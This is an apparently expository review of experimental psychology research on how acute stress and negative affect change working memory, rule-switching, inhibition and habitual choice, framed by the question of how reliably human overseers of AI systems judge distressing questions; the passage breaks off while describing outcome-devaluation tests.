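# Acute stress, negative affect and the accuracy of human reasoning and decisions

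## What acute stress and negative affect are, and how laboratories produce and measure them

Acute stress is the response of body and mind to a single threatening or overtaxing event, such as an oral exam, a near miss on the road or a hostile job interview. It lasts from a few minutes to about two hours. Negative affect is the broader term for unpleasant feeling of any kind (anxiety, sadness, anger, disgust), with or without a bodily response. Psychologists have studied for decades how the two affect thinking, mostly in experiments on healthy young adults. The practical question is how much worse people answer a question that upsets them, and how long the damage lasts. This has recently come up in AI safety because some proposals for supervising AI systems rely on the judgment of a human overseer, who may have to answer distressing questions.

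### Stress, arousal and unpleasant feeling

People use "stress" for several things that need not occur together. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions*, which pools 51 experiments, distinguish acute stress, the recent and passing occurrence of a single stressor, from chronic stress, an ongoing difficulty such as caring for a relative with dementia. Laboratory studies almost all concern acute stress, because subjecting volunteers to months of hardship would be impractical and probably unethical. They are therefore a poor guide to how reading disturbing material every working day for a year affects someone.

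Arousal, meaning alertness or activation, is distinct from both stress and negative affect, and it can be pleasant. Many psychologists place feelings on two scales, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from drowsy to alert. *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress*, a field study, counts workers as stressed only when they rate their feelings below the midpoint for pleasantness and above the midpoint for arousal. By that rule, a skydiver who enjoys the jump has high arousal without stress, and someone who feels gloomy and sluggish has negative affect without stress.

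Stress hormones and feelings can also change independently of each other. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004), in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*, pooled 208 laboratory studies of the stress hormone cortisol. Procedures that only induced an emotion changed cortisol by an average of -0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual values scatter around their average), which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Few studies fell into this group, and some of their procedures lasted only two or three minutes, so a longer or harsher one might have a larger effect. Conversely, very different experiences can produce similar hormone responses. In *The acute glucocorticoid stress response does not differentiate between rewarding and aversive social stimuli*, researchers at the University of Groningen measured similar rises in corticosterone, the rat's counterpart of cortisol,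 in rats that had lost to another rat and rats that had mated.

Koolhaas, Bartolomucci and colleagues (2011), in *Stress revisited*, proposed reserving the word "stress" for demands that exceed an organism's capacity to regulate itself, particularly unpredictable and uncontrollable ones. By that definition, a surprise exam is a stressor but a sad film is not. The distinction matters when applying laboratory results to other settings, because much of the evidence comes from situations like the exam, while much ordinary distress is more like the response to the film.

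### The fast hormone and the slow one

A threat sets off two bodily systems that run at different speeds.

The fast response works through nerves. Within seconds, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, the locus coeruleus, releases noradrenaline across much of the brain. Meanwhile, the sympathetic nerves, which run from the spinal cord to the organs, release noradrenaline in the organs and signal the inner part of the adrenal glands (which sit on top of the kidneys) to release adrenaline into the blood. The heart speeds up, blood pressure rises and digestion slows. Most of the noradrenaline surge in the brain ends within about 15 minutes.

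The slow system is a chain of hormones, and each link has to travel through the blood:

1. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH).
2. CRH reaches the pituitary gland just below and makes it secrete adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH).
3. ACTH circulates to the outer part of the adrenal glands, which respond by making cortisol.
4. Cortisol raises blood sugar and so supplies energy for dealing with the threat. It also acts back on the hypothalamus and the pituitary and damps its own production.

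Cortisol and related hormones may take up to 10 minutes to reach the brain, according to *Role of Glia in Stress-Induced Enhancement and Impairment of Memory*. Dickerson and Kemeny put the cortisol peak at 21 to 40 minutes after the stressor begins. Some of cortisol's effects on nerve cells are quick, but others work by changing which genes the cells express. These slower effects take an hour or more to appear and can outlast the hormone.

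Performance under stress therefore depends on when it is tested. Five minutes after the stressor, noradrenaline in the brain is high and cortisol has hardly risen. By 25 minutes, cortisol is high and noradrenaline has largely subsided. The time of day may also matter, because cortisol is naturally high in the morning, which makes a further rise harder to detect, and falls through the day. In the studies Dickerson and Kemeny pooled, the average cortisol response was 0.14 standard deviations in the morning and 0.46 in the afternoon.

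### How experimenters put people under stress

The standard procedure for producing acute stress is the Trier Social Stress Test (TSST), a fake job interview that Allen, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), in *The Trier Social Stress Test*, call the gold standard of the field. In the 15-minute version used in *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress*, the participant has five minutes to prepare, then spends five minutes telling two people in laboratory coats why he or she is the right candidate, while a camera runs. The two listeners never smile or nod, and in the usual script the experimenter introduces them as experts in analysing behaviour. The participant must then count backwards from 2043 in steps of 17 for five minutes, a task not mentioned beforehand.

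The control group does a less stressful task of the same length. Its members talk alone about a topic of their choice and count up in tens, without a jury or a camera. In another version, the "placebo TSST", they describe their last holiday.

Dickerson and Kemeny's analysis helps explain why the interview works. They sorted laboratory tasks by whether other people could judge the performance and whether the participant could do anything about failing. Tasks that were both judged and uncontrollable raised cortisol by 0.92 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for tasks that were only judged and 0.32 for tasks that were only uncontrollable. Tasks with neither feature (-0.08) and passive procedures such as watching a film (-0.07) had essentially no effect. Longer stressors did not raise cortisol more than shorter ones.

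The Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor Test (SECPT) combines the same two features in three minutes and needs only one experimenter. Schwabe and Schächinger (2018) describe the procedure in *Ten years of research with the Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor Test*. Participants put one hand, including the wrist, into water at 0 to 2 °C and must look into a video camera while a screen shows their own face. The experimenter stands nearby, takes notes and offers no encouragement. Participants are not told how long the test will last, and the experimenter removes any watches from the room beforehand. About 15% of participants pull the hand out early, but the filming and note-taking continue until the three minutes are up.

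Control participants put a hand in warm water, at 35 to 37 °C, with no camera and no observer. The experimenter tells them how long it will take and that they are in the control condition. Schwabe and Schächinger acknowledge that this could affect behaviour, but they think that saying nothing would make participants suspicious. This means nobody in these experiments is blind to the treatment, so part of any difference between the groups may come from what people expect.

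The Maastricht Acute Stress Test (MAST) alternates immersion in ice water with arithmetic. In *The Maastricht Acute Stress Test (MAST)*, Shilton, Laycock and Crewther (2017) gave participants a five-minute briefing and then ten minutes of stress, with five immersions in water at 2 °C and four bouts of counting backwards from 2043 by 17 in between. Participants started again from 2043 after a mistake or a pause of more than five seconds. They believed that a computer was choosing the length of each bout at random, but everyone got the same sequence of 45 to 90 seconds. Three of the 60 volunteers refused to go through with the test. The control version uses lukewarm water and has people count repeatedly from 1 to 25.

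In threat-of-shock experiments, the experimenter tapes an electrode to the participant's wrist and explains that a shock may come at any moment while a certain colour is on the screen, but not at other times. The participant does the same mental task throughout, so each person serves as their own control, and researchers take their measurements during the anxiety rather than after it. One drawback is that the anxiety is about a single, well-understood nuisance.

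To produce negative affect without the bodily stress response, researchers use mood induction. They show a film clip (a death scene for sadness, say, or surgery for disgust), play slow music in a minor key, or ask people to recall and write about an event that made them angry or afraid. Controls watch a neutral clip or write about an ordinary day. These methods are inexpensive and gentle, and tend to produce mild moods. Participants can usually guess what the experimenter hopes they will feel, and may report it out of politeness. Still, the situation of an overseer who reads an upsetting question alone at a desk is probably closer to the film clip than to the job interview, because no jury is watching.

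### Checking that it worked

Schwabe and Schächinger write that experimenters can check a stress induction through self-reports, cardiovascular responses and cortisol levels.

To measure self-reported feelings, researchers have participants fill in rating scales before and after the stressor. Shilton and colleagues used a 20-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, and the average among 52 healthy participants rose from about 31 before the MAST to about 48 straight after it. The study had no control group, but the passing of time is unlikely to explain a rise that large. Blood pressure peaked right after the procedure, but it had already risen when participants read the instructions.

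Researchers measure cortisol in saliva, which participants give by holding a cotton swab in the mouth for a minute or two, once before the stressor and several times after it. Participants are commonly classed as cortisol responders if their level rises by at least 1.5 nanomoles per litre. Allen and colleagues report that the TSST doubles or triples cortisol in 70 to 80% of participants. Across 21 SECPT studies with 1,619 people, Schwabe and Schächinger found that cortisol roughly doubled on average, but only about 60% of those in the stress condition were responders, with rates in single studies ranging from 48 to 84%. They also found that the response was just as strong in the morning as in the afternoon, contrary to Dickerson and Kemeny's older pooled analysis.

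A "stress group" always contains many people whose cortisol barely changed. If cortisol alone impaired performance, the group average would understate its effect on those who responded. For example, if 60% of the group responded, an average loss of 0.2 standard deviations would mean a loss of about 0.33 among responders and none among the rest. But this assumption is doubtful, and Shields and colleagues conclude that cortisol does not act alone.

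Measures of stress often disagree. *Acute psychosocial stress* (Campbell and Ehlert, 2012) reviewed 49 TSST studies that had compared people's cortisol with their feelings, and only about a quarter found a significant correlation. Some of this disagreement must come from timing, since feelings peak during the interview and cortisol peaks well after it, and small samples can miss real correlations. Even so, a researcher cannot tell from cortisol alone whether someone felt distressed. When an experiment finds that "stress" lowered scores, the stressed participants may have felt worse, had more cortisol, or both.

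### Three mental abilities and how to test them

Most of the experiments measure executive functions, the mental processes that let people plan and pursue a goal instead of simply reacting. Shields and colleagues follow an influential theory that there are three core executive functions.

Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind and update it while using it. The classic test is the n-back. In *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave 86 male students a version in which a new digit appeared every two seconds. Participants pressed one key if the digit matched the one three places earlier and another key if it did not. After 4, 7, 2, 4, the right answer is "match". The next digit has to be compared with the 7, so participants must update the list in mind at every step.

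Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch between rules or ways of thinking when the task changes. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards that differ in colour, shape and number of symbols. The experimenter does not reveal the rule and says only "right" or "wrong". Once participants have worked out that they should sort by colour, the rule changes to shape without warning. Continuing to sort by colour is a sign of poor flexibility.

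Inhibition comes in two kinds. Response inhibition means stopping an action already under way. The stop-signal task tests it by having people press a key as fast as they can whenever an arrow appears. On a small share of trials, a tone after the arrow signals that they should not press. Cognitive inhibition means ignoring distracting information, as in the Stroop task, where people must name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green. The distinction matters because stress may not affect both kinds in the same direction.

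People use all of these abilities to follow a long argument, when they hold the earlier steps in mind, drop a reading that turned out wrong, and resist blurting out the first answer. The tests, however, allow only a few seconds per response and no chance to reread, take notes or start again. A loss on the n-back is evidence that one component of good judgment has got worse, but these tasks cannot measure how much of that loss shows up in a considered answer.

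### What an effect size means

The tests have different scales, such as percent correct, milliseconds and number of errors, so researchers convert every result into a common unit. Cohen's d is the average of the stressed group minus the average of the control group, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In small samples d comes out slightly too large, and Hedges' g corrects for that:

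g = d × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)), where N is the total number of participants.

With 40 participants, the correction shrinks the figure by 2%, so the two are interchangeable for most purposes. A negative value below means that stress worsened performance, as it does in Shields and colleagues.

A g of -0.2 means that stress lowers the average score by a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, 58% of stressed people then score below the average unstressed person, compared with 50% if stress had no effect. At -0.5 the share is 69%. The table also shows how each effect would change scores on an exam where unstressed people average 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, and how many participants an experiment needs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold.

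| Hedges' g | Stressed people below the average unstressed person | Average exam score under stress | Participants needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.2 | 58% | 78 | 394 |
| -0.3 | 62% | 77 | 176 |
| -0.5 | 69% | 75 | 64 |
| -0.8 | 79% | 72 | 26 |

The last column grows so quickly because people differ from one another far more than stress changes any of them. With 20 people in each group, chance alone will typically separate the two averages by about 0.32 standard deviations, even if stress does nothing. A true effect of 0.2 is hard to distinguish from a chance difference of that size. Chance differences shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

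The 34 working-memory studies that Shields and colleagues pooled had 1,353 participants in total, or about 40 each, and a combined effect of -0.2. A simple two-group experiment of that size has roughly a one in ten chance of detecting such an effect, and about a one in four chance of showing the stressed group ahead. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 to count as significant, so any experiment that detects the loss will report it as at least three times its real size. A field of such studies would produce many contradictory and striking results even if every researcher worked flawlessly.

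Testing each person before and after the stressor removes part of the variation between people, so a study needs fewer participants. Guo and colleagues used this design and calculated that 34 participants would be enough, assuming an effect of half a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take around 200, and they had 86. Pooling many small studies, as Shields and colleagues did, also increases the sample, but the resulting average mixes different stressors, delays and tasks, and it can include only results that somebody chose to publish or share.

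## Working memory, switching between rules and stopping a response

Across 34 experiments, stress reduced working memory performance by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. The experiments differed in the stressor, the task and the people tested, and in some of them stress improved performance. Whether a similar loss would affect someone answering a difficult question depends on why stress weakens working memory, which tasks it affects most, and whether stress also impairs switching between rules and stopping a response.

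### How stress might weaken working memory

The best-known biological explanation comes from Amy Arnsten, a neuroscientist at Yale University, and concerns the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. When people hold a phone number in mind, groups of nerve cells there keep exciting one another after the number is out of sight, and the memory lasts only as long as the cells keep firing.

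The connections between these cells are sensitive to the chemicals around them. When a person is alert and interested, moderate amounts of noradrenaline attach mainly to receptors that close small channels beside the connections, so signals pass at full strength. During intense, uncontrollable stress, noradrenaline and the related chemical dopamine rise high enough to act strongly on other receptors that open the channels, so signals weaken and the cells fire less. The same chemicals also strengthen the amygdala, a region that handles threats, and the person falls back on quick, automatic reactions.

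On this account, performance follows an upside-down U as noradrenaline rises. A drowsy person has too little and a terrified one too much, so mild stress could improve working memory. The weakening should also reverse once the chemicals subside. The timing partly fits. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025) write in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing* that stress impairs working memory mainly in the first 10 minutes and again after 25 minutes, and they link both periods to stress hormones in the brain.

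Most of the evidence for Arnsten's account comes from rats and monkeys, in which researchers can record from single cells and apply drugs directly to them. Results from human brain scans are less clear. Shields and colleagues cite one study in which stress lowered prefrontal activity during a working-memory task and two in which it raised it. Higher activity could mean the region was working harder to reach the same result, and genetic differences between participants may explain part of the conflicting results.

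A psychological explanation is that attention moves to the stressor. People who have just stumbled through a fake job interview may keep thinking about how badly it went, which leaves less capacity for the memory task. This is compatible with Arnsten's account but has a different implication for overseers. In the laboratory, the stressor (an interview) is unrelated to the task (remembering digits), so any attention to the stressor is lost to the task. When an overseer is upset by the very question they are answering, some of the extra attention might go to the question. The experiments cannot settle whether it does. Shields and colleagues planned to compare emotional with neutral tasks but found only four studies that used emotional material.

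### Three models and their predictions

In *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects*, Weckesser, Grosskopf and colleagues (2026) sort the main theories into three groups and derive predictions from each.

According to attentional selectivity models, stress narrows attention to what matters most for the task, mainly because of noradrenaline. This should improve performance when a task has one clear focus and impair it when people must divide their attention.

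According to resource depletion models, coping with stress uses up a limited supply of mental effort, leaving enough for easy or automatic tasks but too little for demanding ones. Arnsten's account usually belongs with these models, because demanding tasks depend on the prefrontal cortex.

Network shift models describe the balance between two sets of brain regions. The salience network responds to striking or threatening events, and the control network supports deliberate thought. Noradrenaline first shifts the balance towards the salience network. As cortisol rises, the control network recovers and takes over, so performance on the same task could get worse and then better.

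Weckesser and colleagues tested the models with four tasks. In the task in the first column of the table, people look for two target digits in a rapid stream. In the other three, they cancel a key press on a signal, classify two digits in quick succession, or switch between two rules for classifying digits.

| Model | Spotting digits | Stopping a response | Two tasks at once | Switching rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
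| Attentional selectivity | better | better | worse | better |
| Resource depletion | unchanged | worse | worse | worse |
| Network shift, first 40 minutes | better | worse | worse | worse |
| Network shift, 40 to 80 minutes | worse | better | better | better |

The selectivity and depletion models disagree about stopping and switching, so those two tasks should be the most informative.

### What the pooled experiments found

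Shields and colleagues searched three databases for studies published up to March 2016. They included only experiments that compared stress with a control condition in people without a psychiatric disorder. The stressor also had to have been validated in earlier work, involve a demanding task under social judgment, or produce a biological stress response in the study itself. This rule excluded most experiments that merely upset or excited people, so the results apply to acute stress and only indirectly to negative affect. The final set contained 223 results from 2,486 people.

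| Ability | Studies | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 34 | -0.197 | -0.330 to -0.064 |
| Cognitive flexibility | 6 | -0.300 | -0.577 to -0.023 |
| Inhibition, both kinds together | 22 | -0.076 | -0.243 to 0.092 |
| Response inhibition | 6 | +0.296 | 0.018 to 0.573 |
| Cognitive inhibition | 17 | -0.208 | -0.379 to -0.035 |

(One study tested both kinds of inhibition.)

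The working-memory result is based on the most data. The true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.33, calculated from the reported variance of 0.11. This is larger than the average effect, although Shields and colleagues describe the variation as low. If the true effects follow a bell curve, stress improved working memory in roughly 28% of the situations studied. The average therefore poorly predicts the effect in any one situation unless something explains the differences.

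Task difficulty explains some of the variation in how stress affects working memory. Shields and colleagues classed a task as high load if it measured the limit of a person's memory, or if it was an n-back that required comparing each item with one at least three places earlier. They applied similar cut-offs to other tests. Stress reduced performance by 0.303 standard deviations on high-load tasks and by 0.049 on the rest, the latter being statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.023).

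Stress also seems to impair reworking information more than storing it. In a commentary on this meta-analysis, Junhua Dang (2017) pooled the five studies that asked people to repeat a list in the order they had heard it, and found an effect of -0.06, with an interval from -0.28 to 0.17. Repeating a list backwards, which Shields and colleagues did count as working memory, requires people to rearrange it. Five small studies cannot rule out a modest loss in simple storage, but the pattern matches the result for load.

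Following a ten-step argument without writing anything down is a high-load task. If the person can reread the question and take notes, they have much less to hold in memory, and the effect may be closer to -0.049 than to -0.303. No study in the set tested this directly.

Stress had a larger effect on accuracy (-0.234) than on speed (-0.081), although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). This is slightly discouraging for overseers, who can usually work slowly but must be accurate.

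### Severity, study precision and sex

Harsher stressors did more damage to working memory. Shields and colleagues scored each stressor from 0 to 4:

- 0: no social judgment and no pain over a sizeable area of the body, such as watching stressful videos or holding ice to the forehead
- 1: pain or social judgment but not both, such as ice water without an observer
- 2: pain combined with one element of social judgment, as in the SECPT, or a competition for money
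- 3: two simultaneous elements of social judgment, as in the TSST
- 4: situations that mimic a serious risk of trauma, such as 90 minutes of induced hypothermia or an hour as a mock prisoner of war

The effect was about 0.13 standard deviations more negative with each step up the scale, so the fitted line puts the effect of stressful videos about 0.4 standard deviations above that of the TSST. If the typical study scored 2 or 3, the line implies no loss, or even a slight gain, at a score of 0. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every step on an improvised scale has the same effect. Still, reading a horrifying question alone would presumably score 0, and the data provide little reason to expect an overseer in that situation to lose 0.2 standard deviations.

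The effect of stress on working memory was also more negative in more precise studies. Shields and colleagues gave each study points for excluding people who were ill, smoked regularly, had high blood pressure, or used medication or hormonal contraceptives, because these might distort the results. They added up to two points for a settling-in period of suitable length and subtracted one for each mental test that participants had already done. Each additional point made the effect about 0.04 standard deviations more negative. For a high-load task in a study scoring 8, near the top of the range, the predicted effect was -0.519 (interval -0.769 to -0.269).

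There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that the true effect of stress is about half a standard deviation and that sloppy methods hide most of it. First, no group of studies produced the figure of -0.519. It comes from a line that the researchers fitted after choosing the strongest predictors from a long list, which tends to exaggerate effects. Second, the precision score includes the severity score, so part of the apparent benefit of careful methods comes from using a harsher stressor. Even if the figure is right for rested, healthy non-smokers facing a hostile jury, real overseers may smoke or take medication and have often answered a dozen questions already, so the less tidy studies may describe them better.

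Findings on sex differences conflict, so it would be unwise to assume that either sex copes better with stress. Across the working-memory studies that Shields and colleagues analysed, stress did more harm when more of the participants were men, with an estimated difference of 0.44 standard deviations between all-male and all-female studies. But two sizeable experiments by one laboratory, published in 2013, found that stress impaired working memory in women and tended to improve it in men. Shields and colleagues suspect that differences in study precision explain their result, and the sex difference was no longer significant once they took precision into account. Researchers who worry most about sex hormones often recruit only men, and men-only studies automatically score precision points for excluding women on contraceptives. For rule-switching, one human experiment and one rodent experiment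 found more harm in males, but there are too few studies (six) to check this.

Studies in which stress raised cortisol more did not report significantly larger effects on working memory or inhibition. Shields and colleagues also compared their results with experiments that had given people cortisol as a drug. Across all the tasks, stress lowered performance by 0.151 standard deviations, while the drug had no detectable effect (+0.030). On flexibility, the figures were -0.300 for stress and -0.010 for the drug. Even a modest dose of 10 milligrams raises cortisol four to five times as much as a stressful experience does, so the drug was not too weak, and something besides cortisol must contribute to the effect of stress. Noradrenaline is an obvious candidate and fits Arnsten's account. Shields and colleagues also suggest inflammatory proteins, brooding over the interview, and annoyance with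 the experimenter, which might make participants try less hard.

### Missing studies

If journals prefer striking results to null ones, the published average overstates the effect, especially in small studies. Egger's test checks whether smaller studies report systematically larger effects, as this bias would produce.

The test for publication bias gave p = 0.076 for working memory, a hint of bias, and p = 0.118 after Shields and colleagues removed one small study with an extremely large effect. It gave no sign of bias for inhibition (p = 0.377) or flexibility (p = 0.682). The researchers conclude that publication bias is unlikely to explain their findings.

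That conclusion is too strong. Egger's test often misses real bias when there are only a few dozen studies, and with six it detects almost none. Only two of the 51 studies were unpublished. The working-memory average of -0.2 could be somewhat inflated, with a true value of -0.1 or -0.15, and there isn't enough data to distinguish these possibilities.

### Switching between rules

The average loss in flexibility is the largest in the pooled results and the least certain. It comes from six studies with 280 people, and its confidence interval runs from a loss of more than half a standard deviation to almost nothing. Besides card sorting and standard task-switching, Shields and colleagues included anagrams and a puzzle in which people look for one word that links three others. A stressed person might do badly at an anagram for reasons that have little to do with switching rules.

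For an overseer, flexibility is arguably the most important of the three abilities. Many wrong answers come from sticking with the first interpretation of a question despite evidence against it. Rigid thinking could therefore do more harm than a slightly smaller memory, especially since notes help with memory but do little to make people reconsider. Unfortunately, the evidence on flexibility is thin. The 2026 trial by Weckesser and colleagues adds a good deal to it, and its results point the other way.

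### Stopping a response and ignoring distractions

In studies of inhibition, stress seemed to improve people's ability to hold back an action but weaken their ability to ignore distractions. Shields and colleagues offered an evolutionary explanation: a threatened animal benefits from noticing everything striking around it while keeping tight control over its movements, so that it can fight or flee. This explanation relies on both results, and two groups of critics argued that those results depend on how the researchers had sorted the tasks.

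Roos and colleagues (2017) objected that Shields and colleagues had counted the Stroop task as a test of response inhibition. Shields and colleagues reasoned that people must suppress the habit of reading a word to name its ink colour, but many psychologists treat the task as a test of ignoring distraction. Roos and colleagues also singled out an experiment by Chajut and Algom, which had the largest sample and the largest effect among the response-inhibition studies. In it, 160 students took a series of computer tests and then did the Stroop task. The high-stress group took harder tests under time pressure, and the results supposedly reflected on their ability. Roos and colleagues doubted that this amounted to social judgment, and they wanted the analysis to include only studies that had shown a rise in cortisol.

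In *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*, Shields and Yonelinas responded by reanalysing the data. Without the Stroop studies, the gain in response inhibition shrank from 0.296 to 0.193 and was no longer significant (p = 0.069), with only four studies left. Without Chajut and Algom's experiment, it was 0.198 and still significant (p = 0.025). Results did not differ between studies that had confirmed a cortisol response and those that had not. They argued that cortisol is a poor criterion for including studies anyway, because some people, including women on hormonal contraceptives, show little cortisol response even when they are clearly stressed.

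The reply shows that the gain does not depend entirely on one study or one task, but that it shrinks by a third whenever a contested part of the evidence is removed. Dang's table of the individual studies shows the weakness more clearly, because only one of the six response-inhibition experiments, Chajut and Algom's, had a confidence interval that excluded zero.

Dang also reclassified some of the tasks. Four studies had used the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people press a key for every digit except one. Shields and colleagues had classed it as cognitive inhibition, but Dang moved it to response inhibition because it tests withholding a response. The gain in response inhibition then fell to 0.06, with an interval from -0.17 to 0.29. Dang also removed simple reaction-time tests and forward memory span from cognitive inhibition, since neither clearly requires people to ignore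 anything. Four studies of cognitive inhibition remained. Two were doubtful, and the other two found small effects in opposite directions.

Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original sorting. Scores on the disputed task correlate with other measures of sustained attention and not with classic stopping tasks, and errors on it seem to come from mind-wandering. He added that stress affected it much as it affected the other attention tasks (-0.290 against -0.182), and quite differently from the stopping tasks (+0.295). This last argument is circular, because tasks grouped by how stress affects them will naturally show different effects of stress between groups. The correlations are better evidence. Shields still agreed with Dang that the effect of stress on inhibition is an open question.

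Experiments contradict one another even when they use the same task. According to *Association of Exercise with Inhibitory Control and Prefrontal Brain Activity*, Schwabe and co-workers found better stopping in 72 students after the SECPT. Roos and co-workers tested 97 undergraduates on the same kind of stop-signal task and found worse stopping. Shields and Yonelinas acknowledge that none of their moderators can explain this conflict. With samples of this size, such reversals are likely if the true effect is close to zero.

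### A trial of 303 men

Weckesser and colleagues recruited 303 healthy men for a far larger experiment. Most were students, and their average age was just under 25. Each man attended two afternoon sessions a week apart and went through the MAST in one and its lukewarm control version in the other, in random order. After the procedure in the first session he worked for an hour on two of the four tasks, and after the procedure in the second he worked for an hour on the other two.

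Although every man in the trial experienced both stress and the control condition, he did each task in only one of the two sessions, so the results for any one task compare about 150 stressed men with about 150 different men who were not stressed. With groups of that size, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations is about three in four, and for an effect of 0.2 it is about two in five. The trial is still much more informative than a typical study in the pooled analysis, which had around 50 participants, but less informative than one might expect from 606 sessions. It did not test working memory, so it leaves the estimate of -0.2 unchanged.

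Stress had no detectable effect on switching between rules. Men classified digits as odd or even, or as above or below five, depending on whether a circle or a triangle had just appeared. Stressed and unstressed men were both right on about 90% of the trials in which the rule changed (p = 0.91). The estimated loss from stress was a fraction of a percentage point, and if the reported margins are standard errors, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about one.

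This weakens the case for the pooled figure of -0.300, and a true effect of around -0.1 would fit both sets of results. However, the two sets may concern different abilities. In this task, a symbol before every digit showed the men which rule to apply. In the card-sorting test, people must notice without being told that the old rule has stopped working, and then give it up. An overseer who has misread a question must likewise notice the mistake and drop the first reading. Stress could leave cued switching intact and still make people slow to abandon a wrong idea.

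Stress made performance worse on the stop-signal task, the opposite of the pooled result. Early in the session, stressed men needed about 14 milliseconds longer to cancel a key press, on an average of 237 milliseconds, a loss of around 0.18 standard deviations. The gap later narrowed to about 6 milliseconds. The researchers' summary places the impairment mainly in the later phase. That is true of how often men managed to stop, but this is a poor measure because the task adjusts its difficulty to keep the figure near 50%. Stress explained at most a tenth of a percent of the variation in any stopping measure, and the tiny p-values mostly reflect changes over the hour. The small effect and the conflicting directions of the results suggest that acute stress does little to help or harm response inhibition.

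The dual task gave mixed results. Men had to classify two digits that appeared in quick succession, dealing with the first before the second. Stress did not change how often they classified the second digit correctly (p = 0.10). Weckesser and colleagues conclude that stress kept processing efficient over the hour but made people worse at giving the first digit priority. Their estimates support this only weakly. Both groups became faster with practice, but the stressed men sped up by about 38 milliseconds over the two digits combined, compared with 57 for the other group, so any advantage the stressed men had at the start was almost gone by the end.

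Stress also did not affect how well people spotted digits in the rapid stream. The resource depletion model fits the overall pattern best. It correctly predicts no change in the easy visual task and worse stopping, but wrongly predicts worse switching. The attentional selectivity model makes the wrong prediction about stopping, and the network shift model predicts a reversal between the early and late phases that did not appear. Weckesser and colleagues conclude that none of the three models can fully explain the results.

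The trial also tested whether stress hormones cause the changes. Before the MAST or its control version, each man took either 40 milligrams of atomoxetine or a placebo, and either 10 milligrams of hydrocortisone or a placebo. Atomoxetine keeps noradrenaline active for longer, and hydrocortisone is cortisol in tablet form. Saliva samples confirmed that the drugs worked as intended. Neither drug significantly changed the effect of stress on any task.

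This fits the earlier evidence that extra cortisol does not by itself reproduce the effects of stress, but it is weak evidence against a role for the hormones. Testing whether a drug alters the effect of stress requires comparing stressed and unstressed men, with and without the drug. Each of these four groups had only about 76 men per task, so the trial could reliably detect only a very large change, of about 0.6 standard deviations. Stress also had hardly any effect on three of the four tasks, which left little effect for the drugs to amplify. Weckesser and colleagues add that the atomoxetine dose may have been too low for these participants.

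The sample may also have been unusually resilient, since students with high mental ability may have spare mental capacity. The face masks the men wore because of the COVID-19 pandemic may have made the stress test less stressful. For both reasons, the trial could understate the effects on other people. But the MAST still raised stress hormones and lowered the men's mood, so the small effects on performance can't be explained simply by the stress test failing.

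### Older people and people with depressive symptoms

Almost all of this evidence comes from young adults. Only three of the studies that Shields and colleagues pooled had participants whose average age was outside the range 18 to 29. Overseers may well be older, and so might the experts whose judgment an AI developer most wants.

*Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress?* (Mikneviciute, Ballhausen and colleagues, 2022) pooled 12 studies of people with an average age of 60 or more. Stress slightly improved their working memory (g = 0.16, interval -0.01 to 0.33) and had no clear effect on their executive functions (0.07, interval -0.31 to 0.46), although ageing is commonly expected to make people more vulnerable. The researchers mention several possible reasons, including that older people's brains respond less to cortisol and that they control their emotions better. Because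 the studies are few and the intervals wide, the safest reading is that older people do not obviously suffer more. Stress may still affect them in other ways. *Acute stress impacts reaction times in older but not in young adults* reports this difference on a flanker task, which requires people to respond to a central symbol and ignore those beside it.

Mental health may influence the effects of stress more than age does. Neuroscience News' *Stress Hampers Emotional Regulation in Anxiety, Depression & BPD* describes a systematic review of studies of people with psychiatric conditions. The reviewers found that stress was more likely to impair working memory in people with depression, including those whose symptoms were too mild for a diagnosis, and to impair response inhibition in people with borderline personality disorder. The findings on cognitive flexibility were inconclusive. The studies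 differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, so the size of the extra impairment is unknown. Mild depressive symptoms are common, and most of the experiments on healthy students would miss any extra vulnerability that comes with them.

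## Whether stress makes people fall back on habits

Stress could also make people choose badly even when they remember everything they need. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed control from habitual control. Under goal-directed control, people act to get a result and stop when they no longer want it. Under habitual control, a cue triggers a response that has worked before, whether or not people still want the result. Someone who moves house and then drives to the old address after work is acting out of habit. An overseer who keeps applying an old guideline after the instructions have changed may be doing the same. Since 2009, several laboratories have reported that acute stress shifts people from goal-directed to habitual control, but the best-known of these experiments have replicated poorly.

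### Choosing a food one no longer wants

The classic test is outcome devaluation, which researchers used mainly with rats before adapting it for people. It has three steps:

1. Participants learn two actions that lead to two different foods. They click on symbols on a screen. One symbol often brings a sip of orange juice, and another, on separate trials, often brings chocolate milk.
2. They eat one of the foods, say oranges, until they want no more. The juice has now lost its appeal, or is "devalued", while the chocolate milk should be as attractive as before.
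3. They choose between the symbols again, but neither drink arrives any more.

Goal-directed people should stop choosing the symbol for juice and keep choosing the one for chocolate milk, while people acting out of habit should keep choosing both. The last step has to leave out the drinks because participants could otherwise taste the juice, dislike it and learn during the test to avoid its symbol. Without the drinks, they can avoid the symbol only by combining what they remember about the symbols with what they now want.

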